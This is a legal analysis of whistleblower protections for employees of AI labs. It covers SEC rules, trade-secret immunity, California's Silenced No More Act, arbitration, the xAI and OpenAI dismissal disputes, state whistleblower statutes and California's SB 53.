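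The SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract even if the wording never kept anyone silent. Its first such case, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without permission from its legal department. The SEC knew of no witness who had stayed silent because of the promise, but KBR still paid $130,000.

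The rule applies to private companies too. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company in Nebraska, $225,000 because its separation agreements required some departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. The SEC objected that this removed a financial reason to report to it, even though the agreements did not bar employees from doing so. The whistleblowers made the same allegation against OpenAI, so being private would not have been a defence.

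Recent penalties are small. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 over a similar waiver that 148 former staff had signed. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) suggests the penalty was calculated at $1,000 per contract. At that rate, a lab with 500 unlawful agreements would pay $500,000, about a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. The penalty also goes to the government rather than to employees.

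The rule covers only communication with the SEC. A lab could comply by adding one sentence that exempts reports to the SEC, and still forbid employees from telling journalists, safety researchers or the public.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A lab can sue over a disclosure even if the employee never signed anything, because federal and state laws protect trade secrets. A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab's test methods could easily qualify, and the results might too.

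Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, they must disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal.

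The attorney condition lets an employee who isn't sure whether they have seen a violation show a lawyer the evidence before deciding whether to report it. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in any agreement about confidential information, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they later sue an employee who wasn't told.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act's whistleblower immunity has three important limits. It doesn't excuse unlawful access, so an evaluator who breaks into a restricted system to get evidence can still be liable for the break-in. It refers to trade-secret law and doesn't mention breach of contract, so a lab might still sue over the non-disclosure agreement and force the employee to argue that public policy makes the agreement unenforceable. It also requires a "suspected violation of law", so it doesn't protect an employee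 who reports a danger that breaks no law, even in confidence.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either, so employees with a good defence may still have to pay lawyers for months before they can prove it. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken boxes of documents from its offices. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the record didn't yet show what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. The judge also ordered the documents returned.

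### California's Silenced No More Act

California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in January 2022, restricts gagging clauses more directly. The law grew out of discrimination complaints at Pinterest. Ifeoma Ozoma, who made some of those complaints, broke her non-disclosure agreement to speak about her treatment and then campaigned for the law.

The Act is best known for letting people talk about harassment and discrimination, but it also bars employers from using a separation agreement to stop an employee from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". The law defines these to include any conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The same restriction applies to non-disparagement agreements and similar documents that an employer requires as a condition of employment. A clause that breaks the rule is unenforceable. The employer must include an explicit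 exception for unlawful acts in the agreement and give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day period would usually have included exactly five business days.

Unlike Rule 21F-17, the Act does not limit employees to one agency, so they can also tell a journalist. But it protects trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts, and employers may keep the size of a severance payment secret. Its restrictions on separation agreements also do not cover a negotiated settlement of a claim the employee has already filed.

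A lab's false safety report may be unlawful because it could deceive consumers or investors. The lab would presumably argue that a public statement is not an act "in the workplace", but the broad definition makes that argument fairly weak. The Act does not help an employee who knows only that the lab lacks a testing team, unless some law requires the lab to have one.

### Arbitration and Sarah Wynn-Williams

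Many technology workers also agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a judge or jury. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes most such agreements enforceable. The Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) that employers can require workers to arbitrate individually, so colleagues with the same complaint may be unable to bring it together.

An arbitration clause does not stop an employee from reporting to a regulator, or a regulator from suing the company. But if the company retaliates, or accuses the employee of breaking a contract, the clause can send the dispute to an arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is usually private, and the decision sets no precedent. A court can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and normally not because the arbitrator made a mistake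 about the law.

Facebook, now Meta, fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy, in 2017, and she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Her memoir, *Careless People*, accuses executives of sexual harassment and other misconduct and describes the company's efforts to please Chinese officials. It came out on 11 March 2025. The next day, an emergency arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting it, on the ground that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

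The arbitrator found that Meta was likely to succeed in its claim under the severance agreement, according to TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment*. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether the book was true to reach that finding. The publisher, Macmillan, told Fortune (2025) that the order made no reference to the book's claims. The order kept the author from talking about the book, but Macmillan had signed no agreement with Meta and kept selling it.

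The arbitrator ruled without hearing from Wynn-Williams, who says Meta sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years. PPC Land reports that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged violation, plus other damages and profits from the book. Her severance payment was $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, so sixteen violations would cost her more than she received.

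In June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to lift the order and cancel the severance agreement. She says in *SWW Complaint* (2026) that she signed it because she needed health insurance for herself and two young children after a life-threatening complication in childbirth. She also says Meta later promised in public not to enforce such clauses against people who discuss unlawful conduct at work. Her lawyers at Selendy Gay also rely on those promises in *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026). According to Ortutay's *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (2026), Meta replied that she had accepted a large payment and that her book was "divorced from reality". Meta also said an arbitrator had already ruled that the book broke the agreement, but the emergency ruling found only that Meta was likely to win on that point.

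Meta has a reasonable argument that adults should keep promises they were paid to make. The argument is less persuasive here because she says she would have lost medical cover if she hadn't signed. She also signed before California's Silenced No More Act existed, so her agreement did not have to contain the exception the state now requires.

Wynn-Williams says she had reported to the SEC, the Justice Department and Congress before her memoir came out. Although her contract could keep her from promoting the book, it did not prevent her from giving much the same account in Senate testimony in April 2025, less than a month after the arbitrator's order.

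### The companies' case for secrecy

AI labs have better reasons for confidentiality than most employers, because a leak could help a competitor or, as LawAI warns, someone who wants to reproduce a dangerous capability. For example, a lab that finds a way to make its model produce instructions for a biological weapon has good reason to keep employees from posting the method online.

Confidential reporting to the government largely addresses the worry that competitors will learn trade secrets, because federal officials who leak them without authority commit a crime and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold them. It addresses the worry about hazardous information only if the agency can store that information safely and has staff who understand it. An ordinary web form for consumer complaints would not be a suitable way to submit the weapon instructions.

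Neither worry justifies the terms that OpenAI used. A ban on criticism based on public facts protects no secret, and a ban on mentioning the agreement itself protects only the company's reputation. Many reports of missing systems are also harmless. A report that a lab has nobody to run the tests it promised would not help a terrorist build a weapon. A competitor might find it interesting but would learn no valuable technique from it.

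Confidential reporting also depends on officials to act. If Shane Jones could have spoken only to the Federal Trade Commission about Microsoft's image generator, users would not have known about the problem, and Microsoft would have had less reason to block the prompts he complained about. A sensible contract would protect technical secrets but let employees say publicly whether the company did what it promised.

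### What the labs now promise

Some labs have promised to protect staff who raise concerns. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation for good-faith reports, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. The Right to Warn signers wanted a general right to take confidential concerns to the public, which the policy does not give.

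Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this, said the company was removing the clauses from its standard agreements, and promised not to enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a version of the promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that non-disparagement terms would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the terms existed. In the same policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation, and a way to take reports to the board.

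Outsiders have struggled to compare labs' whistleblowing policies because few were public. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an index in which a panel of experts graded seven AI companies. The index found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after the press exposed its exit terms. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI a C. These grades cover the companies' whole approach to safety, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular employee could safely complain. California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, but a company can run one without publishing the policy behind it.

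An employee would struggle to enforce most of these promises. A disclaimer can keep a policy from becoming part of the employment contract, and even without one the employer can later withdraw the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed a telephone company to end a job-security policy that had no fixed duration, as long as it gave reasonable notice and did not take away benefits staff had already earned. A lab could probably withdraw a whistleblowing policy in the same way, but not to justify retaliation that had already happened.

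OpenAI's message to its former staff in May 2024 is more dependable than a general policy because the company told identifiable people that it would not enforce particular clauses. If OpenAI later sued one of them for speaking out, that person could show the judge the message and say they had relied on it.

Even an employee with no gagging clause may have a financial reason to stay quiet, since a public warning could reduce the value of their shares. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and published a warning about AI that drew more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Anthropic had not threatened to take anything from him. A colleague with several years of vested shares would have had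 much more to lose by giving the same warning.

### If the evaluator has signed

Suppose the evaluator in the test case joined the lab in California and signed a non-disclosure agreement, a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration agreement. Reporting to the manager should not break any of them, because the manager is entitled to know about the lab's own tests. But the contract does not protect the evaluator from dismissal unless the lab's whistleblowing policy has become part of it.

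If the evaluator writes to the SEC about the false report, Rule 21F-17 stops the lab from using the contract against them, and the trade-secret immunity covers any trade secrets they disclose in confidence. The immunity also covers a confidential report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because a false safety claim may be illegal deception. The FTC has no binding equivalent of Rule 21F-17, but a court would probably not enforce a contract against someone who confidentially reported a suspected violation to the agency responsible for it.

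Talking to the journalist is riskier. The trade-secret immunity does not apply to that conversation, so the evaluator should leave out technical details and documents. If the evaluator has reasonable cause to believe the lab's false claim was unlawful, the Silenced No More Act gives them a good argument that they may reveal that the lab published it. That argument could defeat a suit for breach of contract, but it would not necessarily get the evaluator's job back.

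After the dismissal, the lab may offer severance pay in return for another non-disparagement clause and a release of all claims. An evaluator who signs will probably give up the right to sue over the dismissal, so a lawyer should read the agreement first. The evaluator could ask for exceptions like those in Peiter Zatko's settlement with Twitter. They could also ask for the right to discuss safety in public, though the lab might then offer less money.

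If the evaluator sues, the arbitration agreement will probably send most claims to a private hearing. At a publicly traded lab, a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley could still go to court. An evaluator who works as a contractor is covered by the trade-secret immunity but probably not by the Silenced No More Act, which protects employees. The immunity would also cover an evaluator at an outside testing organisation, but the organisation's contract with the lab may forbid it to publish anything without permission. A small organisation may not risk losing its largest customer by challenging that restriction.

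The contracts are most dangerous to an evaluator who knows only that a model could help someone kill a great many people. If the lab has broken no law, the evaluator cannot use the trade-secret immunity even for a confidential report to the government. They would have to risk reporting before knowing whether they could persuade a judge that public safety outweighs the contract.

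## The xAI and OpenAI dismissals and California's general whistleblower law

Several of the largest American AI labs have their headquarters in California, where a general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry. An employee who reports a false safety claim doesn't have to connect it to shareholders or find colleagues to join the complaint, but does need reasonable cause to believe that somebody has broken a law. If the company dismisses the employee and gives another reason, the employee also has to prove that the report contributed to the dismissal. Both problems arise in two disputes that became public in 2026, one at xAI and one at OpenAI.

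### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 as one of its first employees. He worked on post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves, and later led work on research tools, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* (2026), by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw. xAI fired him in September 2025. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, he sued xAI and SpaceX, its new parent company, in a California state court.

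Kim says he told his supervisors in several reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, tended to favour some racial groups over others. He also worried that it could tell users how to make bombs or biological weapons, according to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026). By Kim's account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, disregarded Musk's instructions and said "AI will kill us all anyway". Claims Journal reports that Ba allegedly fired Kim just before Kim was due to give the company's leaders a safety presentation.

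In the suit, Kim accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. He seeks punitive damages and compensation, including for company shares he says he lost. xAI, SpaceX and Ba did not immediately respond to reporters, and no formal answer from the companies or ruling has become public. Almost everything known about the dismissal therefore comes from Kim's side.

His lawyers call his warnings "remarkably prescient" because, months after his dismissal, there was an uproar over people using Grok to undress others in photographs. That doesn't help him much, since the concerns he describes were about bias and weapons, and a court will ask what he reasonably believed when he raised them rather than what Grok did later.

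### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy, opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says she was concerned about how well OpenAI could block child-exploitation content and keep minors away from adult material.

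OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, the company says she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI also says her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. No lawsuit by her has become public, so no court has heard evidence from either side.

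### What section 1102.5 protects

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. It covers disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees who testify to a public body holding an inquiry, or who refuse to take part in something that would break the law.

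The section applies to both private and listed companies, and it partly makes up for the lack of a retaliation clause in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act. If an employee in California tells the FTC that a lab advertised tests it never ran, and the lab fires them for it, the employee can sue under state law.

Section 1102.5 protects employees even if reporting problems is part of their job, which matters for safety staff. It also protects them if the person they tell already knows about the problem. The California Supreme Court settled this in 2023, in the case of a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner that he owed her wages. A lab therefore could not defend itself by saying that the manager already knew nobody had run the tests.

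The employee also does not have to say which law they have in mind. In 2019 a California appeals court allowed a prosecutor in Riverside County to pursue a claim although he had not expressly told his superiors that they were breaking the law. But if the case reaches court, the employee must identify a law that they could reasonably have thought somebody was violating.

Kim may have trouble with this. His lawyers say he believed that xAI's "disregard for AI safety was unlawful", but in 2025 no general law required companies to take AI safety seriously. According to the suit, he also complained that xAI's approach "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". xAI could reply that he was predicting violations rather than reporting one. His reports of racial bias look stronger because he says he had already observed it. However, biased answers from a chatbot break discrimination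 law only in some settings, such as hiring.

Beiermeister's protection would depend on what she told OpenAI. Sexual content for adults is generally legal, so an objection to the product itself would not be a protected disclosure. A warning that the product would generate or distribute child-exploitation material might be protected, because federal law bans that material.

The section also forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes an employee "may disclose" a violation. This could help Kim, who never gave his presentation. If Ba fired him to stop him from telling the company's leaders about a violation, it wouldn't matter that they never heard about it.

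An employee who wins can recover lost pay and other damages, and the court can make the employer pay the employee's legal fees. While the case continues, a judge can order the employer to stop the retaliation, and must consider whether letting it continue would deter other employees from speaking up. The employer may also owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which since 2024 has gone to the employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls California's penalties "meagre" for AI companies with revenues above $500 million. The threat of damages is a better deterrent, especially if the employee has lost valuable shares.

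### Proving the motive when the employer gives another reason

In many American employment cases, the employer only has to state a lawful reason for the dismissal. The employee then has to prove that the reason is a pretext, which is hard to do from outside the company. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code instead gives whistleblowers the contributing-factor test that Trevor Murray relied on against UBS. Under that test, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

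Courts applied the two tests inconsistently until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint displays in Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor had told him to spoil slow-selling paint by mixing in the wrong tint, so that PPG would not have to buy it back from Lowe's. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance, and a federal judge ruled for the company because Lawson had not shown that the reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not have to show pretext.

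If Beiermeister sued under section 1102.5, she would have to show that she made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to her dismissal, but she would not have to begin by proving that OpenAI had invented the discrimination complaint. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have fired her even if she had never criticised adult mode.

The most useful evidence on that point would be inside OpenAI, including the date of the male employee's complaint, how the company investigated it, whether the people who decided to fire her knew of her objections, and what the company had done about similar complaints against other executives. A complaint that came before her objections and was carefully investigated would support OpenAI's account, while evidence that managers started looking into her conduct only after she objected would support hers.

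The outcome might not depend on whether she discriminated against anyone. OpenAI could win even if the allegation was false, provided the people who fired her honestly believed it and would have fired her for it anyway. She could still win if the allegation was partly true but the company had overlooked the same conduct in executives who caused it no trouble.

Sayidali and colleagues write that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". That is true of outsiders, who have only two short statements to compare, but in a lawsuit her lawyers could demand emails and question the people involved. They might get fewer documents in arbitration.

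Kim has a different problem, because xAI has not publicly given a reason for firing him. The timing he describes is suspicious, but he also says he complained repeatedly, and xAI could ask why it would have tolerated those complaints and then fired him over one more. Ba's alleged remark suggests contempt for safety work, but not necessarily a wish to punish somebody for it. A jury would probably want to know who arranged the presentation and whether Ba knew what Kim planned to say.

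An employer can win without a trial even under the clear and convincing standard. In 2022 a California appeals court ruled for Sacramento County against a woman who said the county had dismissed her for complaining about being assigned work below her grade. The court saw no need for a jury because the county had such strong evidence of her insubordination and disrespect.

### The 90-day presumption

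Since January 2024, section 98.6 of the California Labor Code has given employees a presumption in favour of their claim if their employer punishes them within 90 days of protected activity. The employer can rebut this presumption. Section 98.6 covers the reports that section 1102.5 protects, so an employee can sue under both.

The presumption matters most to an employee who has little evidence beyond the timing of the dismissal. Kim could use it if he made at least one protected report in the 90 days before his dismissal. Beiermeister probably could too, since Sayidali and colleagues say OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections. In either case, the company would have to produce evidence of a lawful reason.

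The presumption would help Beiermeister less after that, because OpenAI has already given a reason for dismissing her. The dispute would then be over whether OpenAI would have dismissed her for that reason anyway, and section 1102.6 already requires the employer to prove that. The Labor Code doesn't specify how the presumption and section 1102.6 interact.

Both employers and employees can also exploit a fixed period. An employer can wait until the 91st day to retaliate, when the employee must prove the connection without the presumption. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work can make a report first. This second problem seems less serious, since the employer can rebut the presumption with records of the poor work.

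### Dismissal against public policy

Kim's wrongful-discharge claim relies on an exception to at-will employment that California courts developed separately from the Labor Code. The dismissal must violate a public policy found in a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. The policy must benefit the public as a whole and be fundamental and well established when the dismissal happens. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), an employee had told his company that his new boss was under investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The California Supreme Court rejected his public-policy claim because the information served only the company's interest.

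*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) is much closer to an AI evaluator's situation. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and complained to managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. He lost his job, and the company said it needed fewer staff. The court let his claim proceed even though he had complained only inside the company, because federal aircraft safety regulations expressed a fundamental public policy. An evaluator who reports that a lab is releasing untested models is doing much the same thing, but until recently had no regulation on AI testing to rely on.

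An employee who wins a public-policy claim can recover punitive damages and compensation for emotional distress. The claim is harder to prove than one under section 1102.5 because the employee normally has to show that the report was a substantial reason for the dismissal, not merely a contributing factor. Employees often bring both claims, as Kim apparently has.

### What California's general law leaves out

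Section 1102.5 protects only employees, and the public-policy claim also excludes independent contractors. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors to attack their models and evaluate them for safety. But California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Testing models is arguably part of an AI lab's usual business, so an evaluator whom a lab calls a contractor may legally be its employee. LawAI suggests people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could make this argument.

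The section also doesn't protect reports of a danger that breaks no law, because it covers only violations, as LawAI correctly notes. The law firm's page on Kim's suit says the section covers threats to public health or safety, but those words do not appear in it. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which added protection for some AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks.

Journalists are not on the list of people to whom an employee may report. Section 232.5 of the Labor Code might help a little, because it forbids employers to dismiss employees for disclosing information about working conditions and does not limit whom they may tell. Unlike the National Labor Relations Act, it doesn't require the employee to act with colleagues. An evaluator could argue that a shortage of testing staff and tools is a working condition. But the section doesn't permit employees to disclose trade secrets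 or other proprietary information, and a lab would surely argue that its testing arrangements are both.

### Dangers that break no law in New York and Illinois

New York's whistleblower law used to be one of the weakest in the country. It protected employees only if they reported an actual violation of law that also endangered the public. In 1996 the state's highest court ruled against Bordell, who had worked at a nuclear laboratory run by General Electric and had reported that staff might have been exposed to too much radiation. The court held that his reasonable belief that there had been a violation was not enough.

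New York's legislature rewrote section 740 of the state's Labor Law, effective January 2022. The law now protects a worker who reasonably believes either that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough to meet this danger standard. The law also covers former employees and most independent contractors who personally work for the business.

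Workers may report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. They may skip this step if, for instance, there is an imminent and serious danger to the public or they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

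Retaliation is harder to prove in New York than in California. New York's section 740 has no contributing-factor test, and an employer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report. A worker the section does not cover also has no public-policy claim. In *Sullivan v. Harnisch* (2012), New York's highest court refused to create one even for a hedge fund's compliance officer, who said the fund had fired him for confronting its president about improper trades.

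Illinois, like New York, protects more than reports of violations, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that does. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific danger as well as reports of violations. The employee may report to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. Good faith depends on what the employee honestly believed, so the Act should protect a sincere report that a court later considers unreasonable.

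Illinois also gives employers a narrower defence than New York does, one that applies only if the employer acted solely on grounds other than the report. The amended law is very new, so courts have had little chance to decide what counts as a specific danger.

### The evaluator in three states

If the lab in the test case is in California, the evaluator could reasonably believe that its false public report breaks the FTC Act or California's laws against deceptive advertising. Section 1102.5 would then protect what the evaluator told the manager and the regulator, without the letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Dodd-Frank requires. The evaluator should say clearly that the public report is false, because lacking a testing team may be lawful by itself.

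The lab would presumably say that it dismissed the evaluator for talking to the journalist, which none of the three states' whistleblower laws protects. In California, the lab would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the evaluator for the leak alone. In Illinois, its defence should fail if the protected reports played any part in the dismissal. In New York, the evaluator would probably have to persuade a jury that the lab acted because of the reports and not the leak, so speaking to the press is riskier there.

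A complaint about the missing team alone is more likely to succeed in New York and Illinois, because the evaluator could argue that releasing untested models is dangerous even if it is lawful. Without test results showing a specific danger, the evaluator would do best to describe what the model can probably do, for example by citing an earlier version that gave useful answers about making a pathogen.

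These laws apply whether or not the lab is publicly traded. A genuine independent contractor would have a claim in New York but not in California, and in Illinois it would depend on a test similar to California's. New York and Illinois protect reports about the worker's own employer, so they would not protect an evaluator at an outside testing organisation who reported a lab's false statement. California also protects reports of violations by others, as an appeals court held in 2013 in a case about fraud at a recycling company. If the testing organisation fired the evaluator for telling a regulator about the lab, the evaluator could sue in California.

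New York and Illinois offer protection to an evaluator who knows only that a lab's new model could help someone kill a great many people, even if the lab has said nothing false. None of the federal laws protects a private lab's employee acting alone in that situation. Reliable test results would make the danger substantial and specific, and in New York the evaluator might not have to wait for the manager to respond if the release were imminent. But workers generally have to rely on the law of the state where they work. Section 1102.5 would not protect an evaluator in San Francisco who gave the government the same warning unless they could also point to a law that the release would break.

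## California's SB 53 and the duty to keep published safety promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, turned some of the AI companies' voluntary safety promises into legal duties. An employee who finds that a large lab has skipped a test it promised to run can now report this as a violation of the law, and California already protects employees who report violations. The Act also adds a narrower protection for some safety staff who report grave dangers that break no law.

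### How a promise becomes a legal duty

The duties depend on the size of the company and its models. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

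A large developer must publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it makes sure its staff follow the framework. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

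The Act separately forbids any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not misstate its compliance with its framework. A company can defend a false statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith, but that defence doesn't cover breaking the framework. If a lab's executives honestly believed that somebody had run the promised tests, their public report might be excusable, but failing to run the tests would still be a violation.

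Missing safety systems therefore matter more under SB 53 than under fraud and deception laws, where the lack of a testing team is mainly evidence that some statement was false. If a large lab's framework promises tests and the lab has nobody to run them, the lab is failing to comply with its framework, and the employee doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived.

Any employee may report such a violation under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 expressly preserves that law's protection for staff with no safety role. An accountant who notices that the lab has cancelled its testing budget has the same protection as the evaluator who was supposed to run the tests. LawAI considers this increase in what employees can report to be the Act's major success.

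The law's weakness is that each company writes its own rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standard for the frameworks, so a lab that promises little has few commitments it could violate. A lab can also withdraw a promise if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. An employee who reports a breach should therefore note which version was in force when it occurred.

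Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the Act's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law without facing that penalty. Its employees can still report the lie under section 1102.5, which covers violations whether or not anyone can be fined for them.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

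The second protection is for "covered employees", whom the Act defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model escaping control and hurting someone, and a theft of model weights that causes injury or property damage. LawAI notes that a court could read the definition broadly, to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only specialists in catastrophic risk. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify on either reading, but an engineer who finds the same danger while speeding up a model's training might not.

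The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the company could foreseeably and materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

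The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

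These conditions exclude some very large harms. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count at any scale, and that a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times without any "single incident". The protection is broader than the rest of the Act in one respect, because the dangerous model can be below the 10^26 threshold if the company has trained, or started training, a larger one.

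A covered employee may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the Act doesn't make clear which Attorney General it means or whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The first uncertainty makes little difference, since the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. But an employee who reports to a member of Congress could find that the report isn't protected. The same could happen with a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of AI incidents but is not on the list.

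The Act also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making these reports, or reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. If the company retaliates, the employee can rely on the contributing-factor test and ask a judge for an order that stays in force while the company appeals. Luskin criticises the Act for not specifying back pay or damages and for leaving arbitration agreements intact. An employee who has also reported a violation can seek damages under the general law, so the omission of damages mainly harms employees who have reported only a danger.

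SB 53 would not make either of the dismissals in the previous section much easier to challenge. xAI fired Devin Kim before the Act took effect. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister days after it took effect, but sexual content is not one of the three kinds of catastrophic risk.

### The anonymous channel

Every large developer must give its covered employees a way to report dangers and violations internally and anonymously. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses, so directors who receive the reports will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told.

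LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to believe the report to sue over retaliation. An employee with a sincere but poorly founded fear could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then fired them.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, because the company can say it didn't know who made the report. An employee who expects retaliation might do better to sign the report, or at least to keep evidence that a manager had guessed who made it.

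### From the first draft to the signed law

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, after Governor Newsom had vetoed his more demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047. An early text in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) protected all of a developer's employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. It had no "single incident" requirement, and it covered cyberattacks whether or not a human directed them.

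The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded no timely opposition to the draft in April, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0. In July, Wiener used recommendations from the governor's expert group to expand it into a transparency law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*), which gave the companies much more to object to.

According to the Assembly committee, the legislature then amended the bill "to address opposition concerns". It dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower section. The same round of amendments, in early September, added the definition of a covered employee, which excludes most of a lab's staff from the protection for reporting dangers.

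A few changes to the bill helped whistleblowers. The early draft required a risk to more than 100 people, and the final text lowered that number to 50. The final text also added managers to the people who can receive reports, and covered reports of any violation of the new transparency rules.

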